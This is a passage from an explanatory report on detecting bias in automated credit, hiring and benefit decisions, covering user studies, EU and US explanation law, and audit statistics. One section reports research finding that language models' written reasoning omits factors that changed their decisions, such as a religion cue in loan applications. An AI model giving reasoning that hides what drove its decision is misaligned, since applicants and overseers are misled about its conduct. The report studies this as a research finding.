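| Notice of the model's bias, without explanations | −0.29 (n.s.) | +0.09 (n.s.) | −0.21 (n.s.) | +0.04 (n.s.) |
| Notice of bias, with explanations | −0.01 (n.s.) | +0.09 (n.s.) | −0.43 | +0.10 |
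| Notice of bias and of which colleges are women's, without explanations | not tested | not tested | −0.42 | +0.06 (n.s.) |
| Notice of bias and of which colleges are women's, with explanations | not tested | not tested | −0.66 | +0.16 |

Explanations helped participants notice bias when the chart contained the word "gender", but had no significant effect when it named a college. The college chart was of little use to participants unless they knew about the bias, and it was more useful if they also knew about the link between colleges and gender.

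Explanations also made participants' decisions less fair in both versions, even when they had noticed the problem. Approvals of women fell by 13 percentage points with the gender model and 7 with the university model. Some participants adopted the model's bias about the colleges, and one wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Adding the notices undid this effect. Participants who had both explanations and notices recognised more unfairness than those who had neither, but their decisions were no fairer.

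These participants played the role of lender, and each saw ten applicants of both genders before giving a first rating. A refused applicant normally sees only one case, so she would presumably find a proxy even harder to spot.

More detail in an explanation can increase unjustified support for a biased model. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than if it had predicted a pass for everyone. They showed 83 people eight of its predictions. A third saw little more than the candidate's profile and the prediction, another third also saw accuracy statistics, and the rest saw charts of the candidate's data and profiles of similar candidates as well.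 The information was all correct, but none of it showed that the model used only race and gender.

Participants who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and trusted it more than those who saw the least. In their comments, 12 of the 28 people with the least information reported a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other two groups. No participant worked out exactly what the model was doing. In the ratings, extra information made the model seem significantly fairer on race, but not on gender or overall.

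How fair a decision seems to an applicant is a poor test of whether an explanation has exposed bias. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which people were more likely to consider a decision fair if they got clear, individual reasons for it, whether a person or a machine had decided. Such reasons could also make a biased refusal easier to accept.

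Information about groups looks more promising than individual explanations. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, gave 35 human resources staff and 35 job seekers a dashboard comparing how often a job-matching system suggested vacancies to different groups. Most participants correctly identified the most disadvantaged group, though they didn't understand the measures very well. The median score on a test of understanding was 40% before they used the dashboard and 43% after. The experiment had no comparison group that received individual explanations, so it can't show how much the group figures helped.

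*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision-Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports that charts of a model's ethnic bias made people's decisions fairer. The 48 participants made parole decisions with no help, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus charts, in varying order. The average difference between a participant's refusal rates for Black and white candidates was 27 percentage points without help, 19 with recommendations and 14 with recommendations plus charts.

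However, participants made 8, 16 and 32 decisions in the three conditions, and smaller samples produce larger differences by chance. Tossing a coin for every decision would give average differences of about 27, 20 and 14 points. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the experiment found no significant effect from the unequal numbers, but the results are so close to chance that they are weak evidence that the charts had an effect. The charts also did not describe a real model, because the team generated them with random numbers.

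### When a language model explains itself

A language model can write out its reasoning before it gives a decision. The text may leave out something that affected the result, even though it looks to an applicant like a much fuller explanation than a list of four reasons.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models from 2025 decide hiring, loan and university applications. Their program made two versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's religion, and compared the decisions. It counted a factor as an unmentioned bias if changing it caused a statistically significant shift in decisions in one direction and the model cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

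In one pair of loan applications, a single added sentence about religion changed the decision of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In the model's written reasoning, the same debt-to-income ratio was a decisive problem in one version and an acceptable risk in the other. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

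The hiring biases that went unmentioned were similar in size, about 3 to 5 points, and mostly favoured women and applicants with names that suggested they were Black. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift and leave open whether a particular one is unfair. In most combinations of model and factor that the team ruled out, the model had cited the factor too often for it to count as unmentioned.

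In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured 11 types of bias in the reasoning and the final answers of five language models. The correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was below 0.6 in most cases, so the reasoning alone gives at best a rough indication of bias in the answers. Arcuschin's team found the religion effect by changing one sentence and comparing thousands of decisions, which an applicant with a single refusal cannot do.

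## How much explanation can an affected person demand by law?

So far the invented lender has been free to choose what it tells a refused applicant. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, restricts that choice when a computer makes the decision. American lenders have had to give reasons for a refusal since the 1970s, whether a computer or a loan officer makes the decision.

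### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still decide this way if it must do so to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

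Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask for the personal data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, it must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Article 22 also restricts the use of especially sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health, in these decisions. An organisation can use such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it must have safeguards in either case. Sex, age and postcodes are not on the list of sensitive data.

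These duties left a gap when two companies shared the work. A credit agency that calculated a score could say that it had not decided anything, while the company that used the score could say that it did not know how the agency had calculated it. The Court of Justice addressed this on 7 December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). It held that calculating a score for someone's ability to pay is itself an automated decision if another company's choice to enter into, continue or end a contract with that person depends decisively on the score. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), quotes this part of the judgment in a decision against a credit agency that had argued that it did not make the decision itself.

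The SCHUFA ruling concerned scores that one company passes to another. It is less clear how the ruling applies when a lender's staff look at the lender's own score before deciding. If the staff really weigh other evidence, the decision is not "solely" automated, and the applicant has no right under these articles to an explanation of the logic.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading ruling on what the explanation must contain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A mobile phone operator refused a woman, identified in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had found her finances inadequate. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet, a company that rates people's creditworthiness.

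CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her anything more. It had sent her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had predicted her behaviour.

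That judgment became final, but Dun & Bradstreet gave CK no further information. She asked the city of Vienna to enforce the judgment, and the city refused because it thought the company had already done what the law required. She challenged the refusal, and the Vienna Administrative Court had to work out what the company should hand over in practice.

It also noticed that the explanation did not fit the facts. The information CK had received, including the score, suggested very good credit standing, but the assessment that reached the phone operator had made her look unable to pay €10 a month.

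The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said that CK needed at least the following:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the company gave her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data get the same value

The invented lender would have to tell the woman in the south that it used her income of €24,000, her clean payment record and her southern postcode. It would show her the formula and her points: 24 for income, 0 for payment record and 0 for postcode. The intervals are especially useful for detecting bias, because she can't tell that her postcode put her at a disadvantage unless she sees that every northern postcode gets 10 points.

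With this material CK could recalculate her own score. But a single matching result would not show that the company used the same formula for anyone else, so the expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers. The list would have included other people's data, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether CK could see it.

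### The ruling on explanations

The Court of Justice first had to address an old dispute over whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. Article 22 lists human intervention, a hearing and the chance to contest a decision, but does not mention explanations. Only recital 71 mentions them, and recitals are introductory text that helps courts interpret the articles but does not normally create duties of its own. Some scholars, including Wachter and Mittelstadt, had therefore argued that no such right existed. Others replied that the "meaningful information" in Article 15 amounted to one.

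The CJEU sided with the second group. It held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. Its main argument was that this right is meant to help people contest decisions under Article 22, which they can't do effectively unless they understand the reasons for those decisions.

The company must give a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. According to paragraph 59 of the judgment, neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself. The company must meet this requirement even if its model is complex. The person must at least be able to tell which of her data the company used.

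The Court's most practical guidance is in paragraph 62, where it said the Vienna court could find it sufficient for Dun & Bradstreet to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, although the Court did not use the term.

The ruling therefore supports the first item on the expert's list but leaves the others open. A formula is not enough, and the Court cited official guidelines that do not always require a company to disclose the full algorithm. It left the Vienna court to decide what explanation would be adequate in CK's case.

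The Court also considered why CK was refused despite her good score. If Dun & Bradstreet had made a separate profile for the phone operator, she could demand to see it as part of her personal data. The company would also have to explain why that profile's result differed from the one it had sent her. Even an accurate explanation is useless if it describes a score that played no part in the decision.

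### Trade secrets

Under the EU's trade secrets directive, information counts as a trade secret if it is not generally known in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula could easily qualify. Austrian law went further and, as a general rule, ruled out access to personal data whenever access would endanger a trade secret.

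The Court held that the GDPR does not permit such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. A national legislature can't decide the result of that weighing in advance.

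The lender could no longer end the matter by claiming a trade secret. Someone independent would see the formula even if the applicant did not. Showing it to a data protection authority would not make it public, since the authority's staff have a legal duty of secrecy. However, the official would be reading the formula to decide how much to disclose about one refusal, and the ruling does not require the official to check whether it puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Regulators have separate powers to demand material for their own investigations.

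### What someone who suspects bias can get from it

The ruling is most useful when a model uses a protected trait directly. The expert named sex among the data that Dun & Bradstreet might have used. A company whose score uses sex has to say so, because people must be able to understand which of their data went into the decision. The ruling helps less with proxies, which participants in the American loan experiment found harder to spot.

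How much the lender must tell the woman in the south depends largely on how courts read paragraph 62. The lender could list its three inputs and add that an extra €6,000 of income would have changed the decision. She would then know that postcodes matter, but not that northern ones score higher. She could argue that paragraph 62 covers variations in all the data the lender took into account. The lender would then also have to tell her how a northern postcode would have affected the decision, but the judgment doesn't settle whether this reading is right.

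If she won that argument, the explanation could help her with a discrimination claim. If public statistics showed that group B lives mostly in the south, a court might consider them together with the 10-point bonus for the north, presume indirect discrimination, and shift the burden of proof to the lender. But the lender would not supply those statistics, so she would have to think of looking for them herself.

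The lender would not have to tell her its approval rates for either group. She also has no right under Article 15 to know why it included postcodes or whether it tested a version without them. The expert's list of scores comes closest to the records an auditor would want, but CK was to use it to check the formula. To look for a disparity, the applicant would need to know which group each person on the list belonged to, and a court would release their data only as far as necessary.

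### How Austria has applied the ruling

The Austrian authority responded within two weeks, in a circular of 11 March 2025 to the trade association for credit agencies (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). It said it would now expect a high standard. A general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough, and each answer had to address the individual's case. Agencies that claimed trade secrecy would have to give the authority the information so that it could weigh the interests. The authority warned that it could fine agencies that failed to answer properly.

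Later that year it applied this standard to the credit agency KSV1870 and to an energy supplier. In October 2023 a man had applied for electricity and gas through an agent. Within a minute he received a welcome email and then a refusal on credit grounds. According to his complaint, KSV1870 had scored him at 403, and a letter from the supplier suggests that it automatically rejected anyone at 400 or above. When he objected, KSV1870 checked his score by hand and improved it. By the time the supplier offered him a different tariff, he had signed a more expensive contract elsewhere.

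KSV1870 argued it had only supplied a number. The Datenschutzbehörde rejected this argument under the SCHUFA ruling because the score was the decisive factor, and possibly the only one. It found that both companies had failed to explain the logic of the decision. KSV1870 had listed the variables in its score and said they could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The supplier had mostly referred the man to KSV1870's information.

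The authority gave both companies four weeks to explain which of his data they had used, the mathematical and statistical principles of the calculation, how important each input was, and how it influenced the result. An average person had to be able to understand the explanation. This demands much more than a single counterfactual. Under such an order, the invented lender would probably have to tell the woman that northern postcodes raise the score.

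The authority also considered whether the companies could automate the decision at all, and ruled for the supplier but against KSV1870. The supplier received between 6,000 and 10,000 applications a month. The authority calculated that even 6,000 checks of 30 minutes each would take 3,000 hours, the work of about 18 full-time employees, and accepted that automation was necessary for the contracts. KSV1870 had no contract with the man and no consent from him, and the authority found no law that authorised its scoring. It banned the agency from calculating creditworthiness scores for automated decisions about him without his consent, which gave him a stronger remedy than an explanation.

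Austria's Supreme Administrative Court held on 11 June 2026, in line with several earlier judgments, that a person has a right to an explanation only if a specific automated decision has actually affected them (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). A man had asked a credit agency in 2021 to explain its logic, two years after a mail-order company had looked up his score. The lower court ruled for him because scores like his could lead companies to refuse payment by invoice or in instalments. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling because the lower court had not established that there was such a decision.

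On this reading, someone who worries that a credit agency scores her neighbourhood badly has no right to an explanation until a company acts on her score. Consumer groups could ask volunteers to collect their scores, but volunteers whose scores had not yet led to a decision would have no right to have the logic explained.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its own right to an explanation, in Article 86. A person can ask an organisation to explain the role that a high-risk AI system played in a decision about her and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal effects or affect her about as seriously, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, notes that high-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Systems that employers use to select staff,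 or that control access to essential services, can also be high-risk.

*EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, explains that the right to an explanation covers decisions based on a system's output even when a person is involved. This is the main improvement on the GDPR. A lender whose staff read the score and then decide would have to explain the score's role to applicants. The company that built the system does not have to answer applicants, but it is supposed to give the lender the necessary information in its instructions for use.

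Article 86 excludes AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, and other EU or national laws can restrict the right to an explanation. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR remains the main route for fully automated decisions. The AI Act also doesn't define the "main elements" of a decision, so a lender might argue that income and payment history are the main elements in its formula and that postcode is a minor one. The article doesn't require a comparison between protected groups.

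Article 86 appears to have been in force since 2 August 2026, although most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems have been delayed. In July 2026 the EU published an amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) states that the amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of those rules. For credit, hiring and benefits, they now start on 2 December 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the parts of the Act that were not postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to be one of those parts.

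However, the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 does not yet apply to any. An applicant could reply that the Act already lists credit scoring by name and that the legislature did not postpone Article 86. If she is right, the lender may owe her an explanation before its supplier has to help it provide one, because the duty to supply instructions for use is also postponed.

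### American notices of refusal

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, American lenders generally have 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of their decision. If they refuse her, they must give specific reasons or tell her she has a right to them. These duties apply whether a model or a person made the decision. If an applicant passes the model's test but a loan officer turns her down, the reasons must come from the loan officer's review.

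The lender has some freedom in choosing the principal reasons, but the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, limits it. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must name such a factor even if the applicant will not see how it relates to repaying a loan, and the commentary gives the age of her car as an example.

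Under these rules, the hypothetical lender would find it hard to leave out the postcode, because the woman's shortfall on it was almost as large as the gap between her score and the cut-off. The table compares what she would learn under each approach.

| Approach | What the lender would tell her | What she would learn about the northern bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A counterfactual, which the Court of Justice said may be enough | It used her income, payment record and postcode, and €6,000 more income would have changed the decision | Postcodes matter, but not which ones score higher |
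| The Austrian authority's order | How important each input was and how it influenced her score | Northern postcodes score higher |
| The Vienna expert's list | The formula, her points for each input, and which postcodes get the same points | Northern postcodes get 10 more points |
| American principal reasons | "Income" and "postcode" | Her postcode counted against her, but not by how much |

The American letter is the shortest of the four, yet it tells her more about the postcode than the counterfactual does.

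The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) described these letters as a tool for preventing and identifying discrimination, and warned lenders with complex models against giving vague reasons. If a model turned someone down because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason. That reason could hide a proxy for sex, for instance if most people in that profession were women. A lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

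The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that the agency withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, along with a 2022 circular on complex algorithms. The circulars stated the agency's policy and created no duties themselves, so the statute still requires specific reasons and the commentary still requires accurate ones. A lender that gives vague reasons now has less cause to expect action by the CFPB, but state attorneys general and bank regulators can also enforce the law.

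A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a company relies on a credit report. It covers employers, landlords and insurers as well as lenders. If the company also used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, generally no more than four. The law would have helped someone in CK's position, because the company has to disclose the score it actually used. A lender can't meet its duty under Regulation B by passing on the key factors, since they explain the credit score and not the lender's decision.

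Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) reports two other significant changes in the 2026 rule that removed the effects test from Regulation B. One concerns lenders that discourage people from applying, and the other concerns special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. Neither concerns the duty to give reasons, so that duty remains. The letter may still say "postcode", but this now helps the woman less, because it does not show that the lender meant to discriminate.

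The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations challenged the new rule in May 2026, some months before the National Urban League sued. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, according to a later article by Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), and written arguments are scheduled to run until 12 January 2027. Lenders therefore have to follow the revised version in December 2026.

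### Colorado's new law

Some American states have tried to go beyond credit. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad AI law that would have required organisations to take steps against algorithmic discrimination in important decisions about people. The law was due to start on 30 June 2026 but never took effect, because the governor signed a replacement on 14 May (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

The new law, SB 26-189, covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). As under Article 86, a tool can be covered even if a person makes the final decision. Organisations must notify people before using such a tool, and the law also provides for human review. If the outcome is adverse, the organisation has 30 days to explain it. The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, according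 to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026), and only the state's attorney general can impose it, through enforcement action.

The law is not yet in force as of December 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, and covers only decisions made on or after its start date.

The replacement also drops the earlier law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes. The 2024 law would have made organisations look for bias themselves. Under the new one, a refused applicant will get an explanation of her own case, but if she suspects the tool treats her group worse, she will have to find the evidence elsewhere.

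## Can bias be measured from decisions alone?

In early 2021, several dozen Dutch parents complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) that the tax authority had singled them out for harsh fraud checks on their childcare benefit because of their foreign origin. According to the Institute's summary, *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, the authority's letters did not explain why it had picked these parents. Even those who had seen their files could usually tell only that the checks had happened. The Institute therefore looked for evidence in the pattern of decisions.

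### The childcare-benefit checks

The tax authority chose people for checks in several ways, including a risk model that scored applications and sent those with high scores to an official. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher cite the Institute's investigation as an example of an audit with very little access, since the investigators could not query the model and did not have its inputs.

The Institute asked for records on everyone who received the benefit in 2014 (about 528,000 people) and 2018 (about 664,000). For each person, it needed to know which methods had selected them and whether they were of Dutch or foreign descent. The table gives the share of each group that each method selected, according to the full report by the College voor de Rechten van de Mens.

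| Selection method | 2014, Dutch descent | 2014, foreign descent | 2018, Dutch descent | 2018, foreign descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk model | 0.33% | 2.69% | 0.16% | 0.91% |
| Rule for high benefit amounts | 0.48% | 2.63% | 0.61% | 2.13% |
| Fraud programme aimed at childcare providers | 0.07% | 1.05% | ended | ended |
| General checks | 10.37% | 16.56% | 17.82% | 21.17% |

In 2014 the risk model selected people of foreign descent about eight times as often as people of Dutch descent. The usual measures would barely show this disparity. The favourable outcome is not being selected, and 99.67% of people of Dutch descent and 97.31% of people of foreign descent were not selected, so the parity gap is 2.4 percentage points and the impact ratio is 0.98. When the harmful decision is rare, an auditor has to compare how often each group suffers it.

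The Institute used the odds ratio. For each group, it divided the number of people selected by the number not selected, then divided one group's result by the other's. The odds ratio for the risk model in 2014 is 8.39. When outcomes are rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two rates, but when they are common, it is larger. Across all methods combined, the authority checked 21.38% of people of foreign descent and 11.03% of the others, which is 1.9 times as often, while the odds ratio is 2.19. The Institute reads its odds ratios as "times more often", which slightly overstates the difference for the common checks.

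Under European case law, statistics can support a presumption of indirect discrimination if the difference is considerable, or smaller but persistent. The Institute found considerable differences for the first three methods and a smaller, persistent one for the general checks. Decisions and group labels were enough for it to conclude in 2022 that every individual complaint started with a presumption of indirect discrimination, which the tax authority would have to rebut.

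According to an account on the website of Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the two sets of data each took about five months to arrive. The team had to work inside the tax authority's own systems because of data protection rules.

### When only the selected people are known

Unlike the Institute, which knew how many people the authority had not selected, outsiders often know only whom a system selected. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a study for the same Institute, gives the example of a journalist who has the names of students admitted to a course but not of those rejected. She cannot calculate admission rates, but she can compare the share of women among the admitted students with their share in a relevant population, such as school-leavers with the right subjects.

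The campaign group Global Witness looked for bias in Facebook's delivery of job adverts by examining who saw adverts that did not target either sex. In France, women made up 93% of the audience for preschool teaching jobs and 6% of the audience for mechanics' jobs (Napolitano, 2026, *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*). If half of the people Facebook could have reached were women, a woman was about 13 times as likely as a man to see the teaching advert. After the investigation, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Facebook's algorithm delivered job adverts in a discriminatory way. France's equalities regulator reached the same conclusion that October.

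Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French ruling. It had argued to the regulator that its algorithms try to reach the people most interested in an advert, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine. The dispute is partly about which population to compare the advert's audience with, and the audience figures cannot settle that. Meta's argument makes sense if the relevant population is people who already show an interest in repairing cars, but a woman who never sees the advert has no chance to show an interest in that job.

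### Choosing which gap to measure

ProPublica's 2016 audit of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, led to a dispute over which gap between racial groups to measure. The news organisation used individual scores from a public records request and found that, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have a high-risk score. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant much the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups.

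Both statements can be true. In an example from Napolitano, 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 in the first group and 20 in the second are qualified. Suppose a screening tool recommends 80% of the qualified people and 10% of the unqualified people in each group, so that its error rates are equal:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people recommended | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
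| Unqualified people recommended | 5 of 50 | 8 of 80 |
| Share of recommended people who are qualified | 40 of 45 (89%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Share of all applicants recommended | 45% | 24% |

The tool's recommendations are much less reliable for the second group, and it recommends far fewer people from that group. Making the recommendations equally reliable would make the error rates unequal. As long as the groups differ in how many people are qualified and the tool makes some mistakes, it cannot satisfy every measure at once.

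Zaccour and colleagues blame such disputes largely on poor access. Better data would have resolved some objections to ProPublica's work, such as the suggestion that its dataset lacked some of the model's inputs. But the two measures would still conflict even if the company had published everything.

An auditor can at least choose the measure before seeing the results. According to Napolitano, a draft European standard on testing AI systems for bias would require developers to justify a measure for each risk and set their tolerances in advance. It would also require them to test the training data and the system's output, but would only recommend testing what happens to people in practice.

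### How many decisions an audit needs

An auditor who has only a sample of decisions also has to allow for chance. The usual 95% margin of error for a parity gap is

margin = 1.96 × √[a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/m]

Here a and b are the two groups' approval rates, and n and m are the groups' sample sizes. With approval rates of 60% and 40% and 500 people per group, the invented lender's margin is about 6 points, so the true gap probably lies between 14 and 26 points. With 50 people per group, the margin is about 19 points, and the true gap could be anywhere from 1 to 39 points.

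The margin of error depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. A sample of 950 people from group A and 50 from group B has a margin of about 14 points, although it contains as many people as the first sample. In very large samples, as Weerts points out, even a difference of a tenth of a percentage point can be statistically significant without being important.

Zaccour and colleagues simulated how worse data affect an audit. They used two boosted-tree models. One predicted reoffending within three years from records of 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia, and the other predicted who had public health insurance from records of 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State. They trained each model on 70% of its records and audited it for racial disparity on the other 30%, repeating this with 100 random splits. They also made versions of the data with a large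 artificial disparity to see how an audit would perform on a very biased model.

The simulated auditor got either counts by group, individual records with the model's outputs (or a chance to query the model), or individual records without outputs. In the last case, the auditor knew enough about the type of model to train a copy.

Zaccour and colleagues found that counts by group gave the most reliable results, even after they added random noise. This technique, called differential privacy, limits how much anyone can learn about one person from published figures. At a strong privacy setting, the noise changes each count by 20 people on average, which is 4% of a group of 500 but 0.4% of a group of 5,000. Samples of more than 5,000 people gave reliable results at this setting, while samples of 1,000 needed about a tenth as much noise to be reliable.

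"Reliable" here means that the auditor would probably correctly identify which group was worse off. Estimates of the size of the gap were less dependable. With 5,000 people and the strong setting, between 6% and 45% of them fell within the range calculated from the full data, depending on the dataset and the disparity.

Small samples of individual records could reverse the finding. When the true gap was 7 points, the wrong group appeared to be disadvantaged in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500. By the formula above, chance alone would reverse a 7-point gap less often, about 1% of the time with 1,000 people and 5% with 500. The simulation also retrained the model for every split and resampled the data, which presumably explains at least part of the difference. An auditor examining one fixed model would not face that extra variation. With a highly biased model,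 small samples made estimates of the gap less precise but were very unlikely to reverse it.

### Missing inputs and artificial records

Missing inputs could make results misleading even in large samples. Leaving out a single important input when running records through the model could be enough, and it tended to make a large disparity look smaller than it was. Results also became unreliable after the auditor removed two or three of the least important inputs from the insurance data, or five to seven from the parole data.

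Missing values within the records made estimates similarly unreliable. When 1% of the disadvantaged group's values for the five most important inputs were missing, only 72% of estimates on average stayed within the expected range, and only 25% did if the auditor had to train a copy of the model. Copying the model also required much more data. For the parole model, the audit sample would have needed to be about 160% larger.

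None of this affects an auditor who already has the decisions. If the file lists each applicant's group and result, the lender can leave out income and postcode without changing the parity gap. The auditor needs those inputs only to recreate or explain the decisions.

Synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of real ones, were the worst substitute for real records. Zaccour and colleagues tried four generators. One always produced data in which groups appeared to be treated equally, even when the real disparity was large, and the others understated the disparity. The team concludes that organisations could routinely publish noisy counts by group, but that these should not replace individual records for auditors who want to investigate further.

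### When nobody has recorded the groups

Every calculation so far requires group labels. An auditor without them can try to infer each person's group from other information, but the resulting errors can make the measured bias either too large or too small.

Suppose the invented lender has no group labels, and an auditor assigns all northern applicants to group A and all southern ones to group B. Since 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north, the guess is right for 80% of people. The lender approves about two thirds of northern applicants and one third of southern ones, so the auditor reports a gap of 33 points, when the true gap is 20. The postcode determines the guess and also affects the decision, so the auditor counts members of group B who benefit from a northern address as members of group A.

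Suppose the auditor instead guesses each applicant's group from their surname. This is also right for 80% of each group, but the mistakes are unrelated to who gets a loan. Each guessed group is a mixture of the two real groups, so the approval rates come out at 56% and 44%, and the gap shrinks to 12 points. An auditor who knew the error rate could correct for the mixing, but the same correction would make the postcode estimate even worse.

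Zaccour and colleagues cite earlier research that found inferred labels unreliable for measuring disparities. Blattner's team inferred ethnicity from names and addresses, so its estimates could contain errors from both sources.

The Dutch investigation used a rough version of the same approach. The Institute inferred descent from nationality, second nationality and how recently a person had entered the population register. Someone born in the Netherlands to immigrant parents, with only Dutch nationality, would therefore be counted as of Dutch descent. If the authority's methods also selected such people more often, the true disparity was larger than reported.

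The case also shows why group labels are sensitive. Earlier official investigations had found that the tax authority unlawfully recorded second nationalities and used nationality data in fraud investigations. The Institute then needed data on second nationality, among other facts, to measure the harm.

### What EU law allows

The GDPR's limits on sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, also apply to bias testing. The AI Act contains an exception for such testing, and an amendment widening it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

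The old exception covered only developers of high-risk systems. The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* now also covers organisations that use those systems, and developers and users of other AI systems and models. A lender that bought its credit model from a supplier can therefore use the exception itself. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) argues in its recitals that bias can also come from how an organisation uses a system, and that tools outside the high-risk category can still keep people from public services. The change is also meant to let developers start testing before their duties for high-risk systems begin.

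The testing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
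- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

"Strictly necessary" is a high standard in European law, as IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* noted about the earlier version. The simulations by Zaccour and colleagues could help an organisation meet that standard, since they are evidence that synthetic data can hide a disparity.

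The fourth condition seriously hinders outside auditors. The lender could use applicants' ethnic origin to test its own model, but the exception would not let it share those labels with a university team. Even if the team worked inside the lender's systems, as the Dutch investigators did at the tax authority, this would apparently still count as access by another party. The lender could presumably run the calculation itself and give the auditor only the counts by group. An outside auditor who needs individual records that show ethnic origin must find another legal basis.

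Sex and age are not sensitive data under the GDPR, so an organisation can test for those disparities under the ordinary data protection rules.

Article 4a permits organisations that use AI systems to test for bias but does not require them to. A lender that never asks about ethnic origin, for example, does not have to start. Developers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to look for bias, but that duty has been postponed.

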